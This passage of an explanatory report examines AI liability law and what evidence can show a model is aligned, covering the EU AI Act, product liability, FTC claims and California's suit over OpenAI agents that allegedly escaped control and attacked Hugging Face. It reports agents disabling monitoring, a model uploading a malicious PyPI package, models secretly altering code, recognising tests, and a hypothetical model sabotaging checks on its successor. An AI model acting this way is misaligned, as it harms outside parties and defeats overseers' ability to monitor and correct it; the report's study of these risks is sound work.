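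SB 53 sharpens this trade-off because it fines developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. A lawyer would probably advise the language model's developer to replace "20 days" with "sufficient time". Companies have some reasons to resist that advice, since customers and employees read these documents and the EU Code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of capability. It would be safer not to rely on those reasons. A law could let developers choose their tests but require every framework to include a measurable threshold, a date for each test, and the name of the person who can stop a release. Stelling and colleagues' peer ceiling suggests that this is feasible, since it consists entirely of practices that at least one company had already adopted.

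That would make promises easier to check without making them any stronger. Anthropic also tests itself against another set of public goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, some of which are quite specific. In February 2026 it aimed to build an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company compared the two and marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The goal was measurable and the comparison sensible, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

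Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on this point. It writes in its scaling policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. In November, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. Developers could still choose their methods under such a law, but someone else could judge their evidence inadequate.

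## What happens when a regulator or court examines the evidence

A developer usually judges its own evidence before release, or pays someone else to do it. If something later goes wrong, a regulator or an injured person's lawyer may go through the same evidence looking for mistakes. They may also ask for material the developer never included, such as emails, logs and old versions of the model.

### Burden and standard of proof

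The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, the person suing must show that a claim is more likely true than not. EU countries set their own standards, which often require a high degree of probability, according to the Council of the European Union's text of the new Product Liability Directive.

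The standard of proof can decide a case. Suppose a company updates its eye-disease detector, and the share of cases it detects falls from 87% to 70%. The new version misses one patient's disease, and the patient loses the sight in one eye and sues. Out of 100 people with the disease, the old version would have missed 13, and the new one misses 30. The old version would therefore have caught at least 17 of those 30, so the chance that the update caused this patient's missed diagnosis is at least 17/30, or about 57%. That is enough if the patient has to show that the update was more likely than not to blame, but probably not if the court requires a high degree of probability.

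The company may have much better evidence than this. If it kept the old version of the software and the patient's photographs, an expert could run that version on the photographs and find out whether it would have caught the disease.

A file that satisfied an assessor often doesn't contain the answers to such questions. The assessor checked whether the detector met certain requirements, probably before this update existed, and relied largely on material from the company. The court has to decide about one update and one patient, and the patient's lawyers can bring their own experts. A certificate may help show that the company was careful, but the court doesn't have to agree with the assessor. Even the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, not a patient's right to compensation.

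### What EU authorities can demand

The table shows the main powers in the amended AI Act, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models are already in use, but the high-risk rules don't apply to the hiring tool until December 2027.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
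|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Usually a national authority | The AI Office |
| Documents | Everything necessary to demonstrate conformity | The documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information necessary to assess compliance |
| Logs | Those the developer controls | No separate rule |
| Training and test data | Full access, where relevant and necessary | No separate rule |
| Source code | Only if necessary, and if tests and documents have proved insufficient | On request, for an evaluation |
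| Maximum fine for misleading answers | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

If applicants complain that the hiring tool marks down people with career gaps, an official could ask for the logs and test data and repeat the company's comparison. After a serious incident, the developer must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause, such as by retraining the model.

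The higher of the two maximum fines normally applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €20 million for a misleading answer about a high-risk system. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower maximum applies. A hiring company with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €10,000, which may be less than an honest answer would cost it.

The AI Office can also evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It may do this to assess compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require new safeguards or, where necessary, have the model withdrawn. In these evaluations, the developer no longer controls which tests count, as it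 largely does in its own Model Report.

The AI Office also supervises most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. It can send such a developer a simple request, which the developer may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the Office makes a formal decision instead, the developer must answer. Refusing can cost up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €270,000 a day for the company with €2 billion in annual turnover.

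Some of the Act's checks only concern whether the paperwork is complete. Under Article 83, an authority must make a developer supply a missing CE marking, declaration of conformity or technical file, however well the product works. But under Article 82, an authority can still act against a dangerous product when its file is complete.

### When an EU court may presume a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, gives people a right to compensation for harm from defective products. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market on or after that date. Software now counts as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

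The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. The patient whose eye disease was missed can therefore bring a claim under the directive, but an applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected can't use it to claim lost salary.

The patient must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect.

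One missed case doesn't prove a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a detector to catch everything. The old version's better performance doesn't prove one either, since under the directive a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective. But the court also considers how the company presented the product. If the instructions stated that the software detects 87% of cases and the new version detects only 70%, the patient has a strong argument. If the software is otherwise defective, a warning that it misses some cases doesn't change that.

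To get evidence, the patient first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents from its existing records, such as a table of test results for each version, and explain them in terms the patient can understand.

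The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the recitals, this includes a product that can't keep the logs the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

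Even if the company discloses everything, the case may be too technical for the patient to prove. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulties, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. A 57% chance would plausibly count as "likely", so the patient could win in a country where the usual standard of proof would have defeated the claim.

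The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by running the old version on the patient's photographs and showing that it would have missed the disease too.

A company's breach of a safety rule therefore helps the patient's case much more than compliance helps the company's defence. Compliance excuses the company only if it caused the defect, for instance because the law required a feature that turned out to be dangerous.

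The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. Proving that its own staff didn't know isn't enough. A test on 200 people with the disease would almost certainly have shown a fall from 87% to 70%, so the defence would fail here even if the company never ran such a test. The company also can't argue that the defect arose after the original sale, because it remains responsible for updates under its control.

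### A reasonable basis before the advertisement

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. For decades it has treated a claim about a product's performance as an implied statement that the company had a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. If a company guesses that its software is 98% accurate, advertises that figure, and only later runs a test that confirms it, the advertisement was still deceptive when it appeared.

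What counts as reasonable depends on the product, the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company that says "tests show" must have such tests. If the case goes to court, the company produces the evidence it relied on, and the FTC has to prove that the evidence was inadequate.

The FTC applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed that the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from AI programs. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it to be 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had also said that the tool's developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained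 only on academic writing, so it could not effectively classify other text.

If half the texts in a test come from people and half from AI, tossing a coin gets 50% right, so a tool that is 53% accurate is close to useless. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 blog posts by human writers with a tool that is equally accurate on human and AI text. The tool would wrongly label 20 of the posts as AI-written if it were 98% accurate, and 470 if it were 53% accurate.

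Workado could have discovered a gap this large by testing just 100 blog posts and similar texts. If 53 answers had been correct, the exact 95% interval would have run from about 43% to 63%, far below 98%. A high score on academic papers might have justified an accuracy claim for such papers, but not for all text.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars the company from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable" evidence. How much evidence this standard requires for AI is not yet clear. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that the evidence will include information about how the company trained and tested the model.

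The hiring company could break the same rule even if its paperwork is in order. For example, if it advertised that its tool "finds 75% of the best candidates", its signed test report wouldn't support the claim, because the 75% figure measures the tool's agreement with recruiters.

### Reasonable care, and whether a standard is a defence

A person whom a product injures in the US can also sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, given what the company knew or should have known at the time. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. It is negligent to skip a precaution if

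B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to test each update of the eye-disease detector on new patients. Without the test, there is a 2% chance that a bad version reaches clinics and causes $10 million in losses. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000, which is more than the test costs, so the company should pay for it. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but they also weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it could prevent.

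The company's own records can help either side. Minutes may show that managers considered the test and had a good reason to postpone it. But if the file also contains an engineer's warning that the new version was missing more cases, the patient's lawyers can use that warning to show that the company knew. If the company ignored the findings of its risk assessment, having done a thorough one gives it little protection.

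Following an industry standard is usually evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Few other tugs had radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, because radios were cheap and useful and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer that met ISO/IEC 42001 could still be held liable if a cheap and obvious test would have exposed the fault. Meeting a government safety rule generally isn't a complete defence either, though breaking one is often strong evidence of negligence.

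Lawmakers can give compliance more weight, as Texas did for companies that follow NIST's Generative AI Profile. Federal law also protects some manufacturers of medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval shields a device's manufacturer from many claims under state law. In 1996 it had refused this protection for a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review is mainly about whether a device is equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices come through the 510(k) route, so their developers can't count on FDA clearance to defeat a negligence claim.

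### California against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is mostly about what OpenAI should have known. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for evidence from OpenAI in late September, and the state sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during these tests and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that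 its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two cases that the state would have to argue differently. To prove that OpenAI ignored the signs, it would need evidence that someone saw them, such as an alert that an employee opened and closed. If OpenAI missed them, the state would have to argue that a careful developer would have had monitoring that caught them. OpenAI's logs from those weeks are therefore likely to matter more than its published policies.

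The complaint also says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The company's grounds for that assurance when it made it matter, as they did for Workado's 98% claim and as they do under SB 53's ban on false statements.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general's evidence includes two of OpenAI's own publications. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came out after the July attack, so they don't by themselves show what OpenAI knew at the time. The attorney general also described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", as quoted in The Straits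 Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Incidents before July would help show that the attack was foreseeable, but later ones would do little to show this.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It told Boone that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

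The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that nobody had a reliable way to contain such agents. But it could also help the state, because a problem every lab knows about is easier to foresee, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a common practice can still be careless. The improvements since July are relevant to whether a judge needs to order further changes, but they don't show that the safeguards were adequate in July.

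No court has yet ruled on these questions. Complete safety documents won't do much to defend OpenAI if the state proves that the company received clear warnings before the attack and that a careful developer would have stopped the tests. But if OpenAI shows that it had good reason to trust its test environment, gaps in those documents won't prove that it was careless.

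## What the rules imply for the claim that a model is aligned

California's case against OpenAI is about whether the company should have foreseen what its agents did. A developer that calls its model "aligned" makes a much bigger claim: that the model pursues the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is testing it. The main AI laws and standards don't require a developer to prove this claim, but several require the developer to assess risks whose size depends on whether the claim is true.

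"Aligned" combines three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence the rules accept | What the evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows its developer's policy on tested inputs, with failures at a stated rate | Test results, such as refusal rates | An upper limit on the failure rate for similar inputs |
| The model has no hidden aim that it would act on only outside testing | Alignment tests, red-teaming and the developer's own reasoning | That a hidden aim exists, if a test exposes one, but very little if none does |
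| The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it had a hidden aim | Capability tests, descriptions of safeguards and outside reviews | That this version probably lacks the ability or the opportunity |

The claim about tested inputs is an ordinary statistical claim. If a developer counts nine harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests, it can report the rate with a confidence interval, and an outsider can check that rate by sending the language model new requests.

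A hidden aim is harder to rule out. Suppose a model writes code for its own developer and has developed a tendency during training to preserve its own behavior in later versions. It does good work whenever it appears to be being tested, but in ordinary use it occasionally leaves a flaw in the software that checks the next model. Its test results would look the same as those of a model without this tendency.

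To defend the claim about catastrophe, a developer can concede that the model might have a hidden aim but argue that the model is too weak or too restricted to do much harm. Frontier frameworks rely heavily on this argument because their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do.

### A 10% suspicion, before and after the tests

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model hides an aim. The developer runs a large suite of alignment tests, and the model passes all of them. A model with a hidden aim might recognise the tests and pass the whole suite 95% of the time. A model without one might pass 99% of the time, because even a harmless model can stumble on a badly written test. The regulator can use Bayes' rule to work out the new probability of a hidden aim:

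(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

The tests have reduced the regulator's suspicion that the model has hidden aims by less than half a percentage point. The reduction would be much larger if models with hidden aims usually revealed them during testing.

| Chance that a model with a hidden aim passes | Probability of a hidden aim after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
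| 10% | 1.1% |

More tests of the same kind don't help much. Even ten independent suites with the original pass rates would only reduce the probability to 6.9%, and in practice the suites wouldn't be independent, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the next. For the same reason, 2,995 clean answers can support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand on similar inputs but provide almost no evidence about hidden aims.

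The 10% is an assumption, and people disagree about it. If the model passes the suite, someone who starts at 1% ends at about 0.96%, and someone who starts at 30% ends at about 29%, so passing would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement.

A failure is much more informative than a pass. With these figures, failing the suite would raise the chance that a model is hiding an aim from 10% to 36%. Tests have also exposed real problems. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four kinds of alignment failure in frontier models acting as agents in high-stakes simulations. In some of these, models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such results give a developer something to fix, which is a good reason to keep testing even though a pass proves little.

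### Models that recognise a test

The value of a passed test as evidence of alignment therefore depends mainly on whether models can distinguish tests from real use. Several recent findings suggest that they often can.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, describes a short trial by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misalignment. But the model remarked so often on probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

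METR (2026), another independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This operating record wouldn't have existed before release.

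A model can also mistake real use for a test. In one of the summer's security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that it was. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model still took offensive actions. A model's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to what it has recognised, and an evaluator who takes it literally could misjudge the value of a test.

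Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real work, but some dangerous opportunities rarely occur in ordinary use. If a model finds both an unguarded copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and a payment card, it could suspect a test from that coincidence alone.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that this is a general problem with AI regulation. They define an "audit gap" between the access to a model that a rule's evidence assumes and the access that outside evaluators can get.

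An evaluator's access to a model can be ranked on five levels. At the lowest, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. The second level adds documents about the model. The third adds some internal data, such as activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The fourth includes the full weights and the training data, and the fifth relies on a state's legal powers. Evaluators mostly work at the lowest levels, under voluntary agreements.

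Seth and Sankarapu apply this scale to 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are included for comparison, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. They rate 16 of the 21 as partly checkable. They rate the EU's high-risk rules, SB 53 and SB 1047 as needing access that evaluators don't have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, does best because it mostly covers narrow properties that anyone can test.

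Their table of claims and evidence explains these ratings.

| Claim | Tests of behavior | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or lack of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model doesn't deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The table leaves out the claim developers make most often, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Behavioral tests provide better evidence for this than for the absence of a hidden aim. If experts with good tools spend a month trying to get a model to carry out a cyberattack and fail, the model probably can't do it. The main doubt is whether the model deliberately performed badly.

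Seth and Sankarapu call for three changes. Lawmakers should state explicitly what behavioral tests can establish, and should set different standards for measurable properties and for the absence of hidden ones. Evaluators who already test models before release should also get access to the models' internals. Seth and Sankarapu would make this access voluntary at first, because they accept that the methods aren't mature enough for a legal mandate.

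### Whether the law demands proof

Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice require a developer to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control and to justify the risk that remains. They don't require it to prove that the model has no hidden objectives. The paper starts from the premise that AI rules now require evidence of this, which is more than these texts demand.

California's SB 53 similarly requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model the developer uses internally gets around oversight. If a model deceives its developer to subvert controls outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident. Legislators therefore planned for hidden aims to be discovered while models are in use, which would make little sense if they had required developers to rule out such aims first.

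Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge this in an appendix. They list a transparency report and incident reporting as SB 53's explicit requirements, then infer that the law assumes developers can establish that certain dangers are absent. SB 53's poor rating depends on this inference, because they assign SB 53 and Article 55 the same level of access but rate Article 55 as partly checkable. They also state that SB 53 has no civil penalties, although the attorney general can seek them. SB 53 was one of only four instruments in the inventory that they checked against the legal text.

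A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. A developer can't estimate the risk of loss of control without some view about whether the model has hidden aims. If the developer tells the AI Office that the risk is low because the model passed its alignment tests, it is relying on results that would look almost the same if the model had a hidden aim. The developer would have met its duty to assess the risk, but the assessment could still be badly wrong.

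A developer takes on more legal risk if it volunteers a stronger claim, such as that its model "has no hidden goals". It might have to show reasonable grounds for that claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements and the FTC's rule on performance claims. A careful lawyer would change the claim to "our tests found no evidence of hidden goals", which can be true even if the model has them.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

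Anthropic has published one of the most detailed arguments about hidden aims in its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, the company's second Risk Report under its current policy came out on 14 August and runs to 186 pages. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the corresponding risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, as "low", which is one step higher. The August report mainly covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally.

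Anthropic defines misalignment as a "latent property of a specific computation". A computation can be misaligned even if the output looks harmless. On this definition, no record of outputs could prove that a model is aligned, so the company argues about expected harm instead. It divides misalignment into a known kind, an unknown kind that occurs across a wide range of inputs, and an unknown kind that occurs only in particular contexts. For each kind:

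expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has unknown, widespread misalignment, and safeguards would prevent half the harm. The expected harm is then 1% of what such a model would cause without safeguards. If the company underestimated the chance because the model could tell it was being tested, and the chance is really 8%, the expected harm is four times as large. Anthropic mostly describes these factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so a reader can't easily calculate how much a mistake in one of them would change the expected harm.

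Most of the argument relies on Anthropic's claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving signs. If models could hide their scheming, a lack of visible scheming would be only weak evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

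In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects to the company's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. He argues that the tests might be quite reliable for a harmless model but much less reliable for a dangerously misaligned one. The earlier calculation uses 95% for this reason, since how much a pass can reduce suspicion depends only on how models with hidden aims behave. He also points out that a context in which a model misbehaves could be one where it is confident that nobody is testing it, in which case testers would be least likely to find the misalignment that matters most.

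### Why METR agreed

On 20 October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

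METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

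METR therefore accepted that the models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but not that Anthropic had shown the models had no hidden aims. In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted a conclusion about automated research in the February report but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This is far short of a catastrophe, but developers can no longer argue that their models completely lack the relevant abilities, and have to argue about how far a rogue deployment could get.

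Outside reviewers may also see evidence that they can't share. METR had much deeper access for its November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

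### Searching inside the model

If outputs can't reveal a hidden aim, another option is to look for it in the model's internal computations. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior through these computations, and they have had some success finding aims that other researchers planted.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to get high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even where this made its answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and didn't find it.

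This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model's behavior. With only three successes, the exact 95% interval for the success rate of such teams runs from 29% to 100%, and all three teams studied the same model. If a team would find a hidden aim only 29% of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would reduce the regulator's 10% suspicion to 7.3%. At a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to 1.1%, so it would be well worth estimating the detection rate more precisely.

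A more fundamental limit is that researchers know what hidden aims they planted. Nobody has a confirmed example of a hidden aim that arose naturally in a frontier model, so the detection rate for such aims can't be measured. A natural aim might also be spread more thinly through the network than a planted one.

Another technique uses a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score for something such as deception from a model's activations. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false.

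For their proposed pilot, Seth and Sankarapu would combine three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts the relevant behavior from the model's activations
- an experiment that disables or replaces parts of the model's computation to see whether the behavior changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An independent body would set minimum results in advance. The evaluator would repeat the work on secure hardware, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over its model, and would publish the outcome even if the developer failed. According to the paper, the probes and some of the smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The full set isn't yet feasible for the largest models.

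These are good rules for a test, especially the duty to publish failures, but they exclude any claim that the evaluator can't check on a fixed set of examples. "This model has no hidden aim" is probably such a claim. The pilot's main example is instead a claim that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The pilot could therefore give developers better evidence about known behaviors, but it would leave the paper's central problem mostly unsolved. Seth and Sankarapu do say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

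### Safety cases with stated confidence

Critics of the audit gap argument reply that no industry demands certainty. A developer could set out a safety case, state how confident it is in each claim, and let a regulator decide whether the total risk is tolerable. Lee and colleagues argue that explicit claims, evidence and points of comparison make it easier to judge risks consistently, even when nobody has observed the harm.

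Weak reasoning would also be easier to see with numbers. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only 66% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Independent safeguards instead raise confidence. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim and a 10% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it had one, the chance of both is 1%.

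Whether a model has a hidden aim and whether it could cause a catastrophe may not be independent. An ability to plan in secret would help a model hide its aim from testers and get past safeguards. If 10% of models have a hidden aim and half of those could cause a catastrophe, the chance of both is 5%. Monitoring a model in use can strengthen a safety case by catching behavior that tests missed, but only if the monitors can recognize it.

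Stating a confidence level also doesn't add evidence. If Anthropic wrote "2%" instead of "very unlikely", readers could spot disagreements faster, but the 2% would still come largely from expert judgement.

### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to replace these judgements with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts such a system would need. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines mathematically which effects are unacceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's actions meet the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that they do. The AI's aims wouldn't matter if the verifier had to approve every action.

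The usual objection to safety proofs is that nobody can write a good enough specification or world model. To prove that an AI will never help cause a mass poisoning, its designers would have to define "help", decide whether a chemistry lesson counts, and predict what people will do with an answer. Proofs about neural networks so far cover much narrower properties, such as that a collision-avoidance system will not give particular bad advice.

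The chance that the world model is wrong also limits the value of the bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong).

Suppose the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The developer can then guarantee only that the risk is at most about 1%, and that 1% is a judgement.

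Supporters reply that a guarantee needn't cover the whole world. Engineers understand a power grid or a chemical plant well enough to model it, and if an AI controlled one, a verifier could block every action outside proven limits. This seems promising where the AI acts only through a few controls. But a general-purpose model that talks to millions of people acts mostly by influencing what they do, and no one has a world model that covers that influence.
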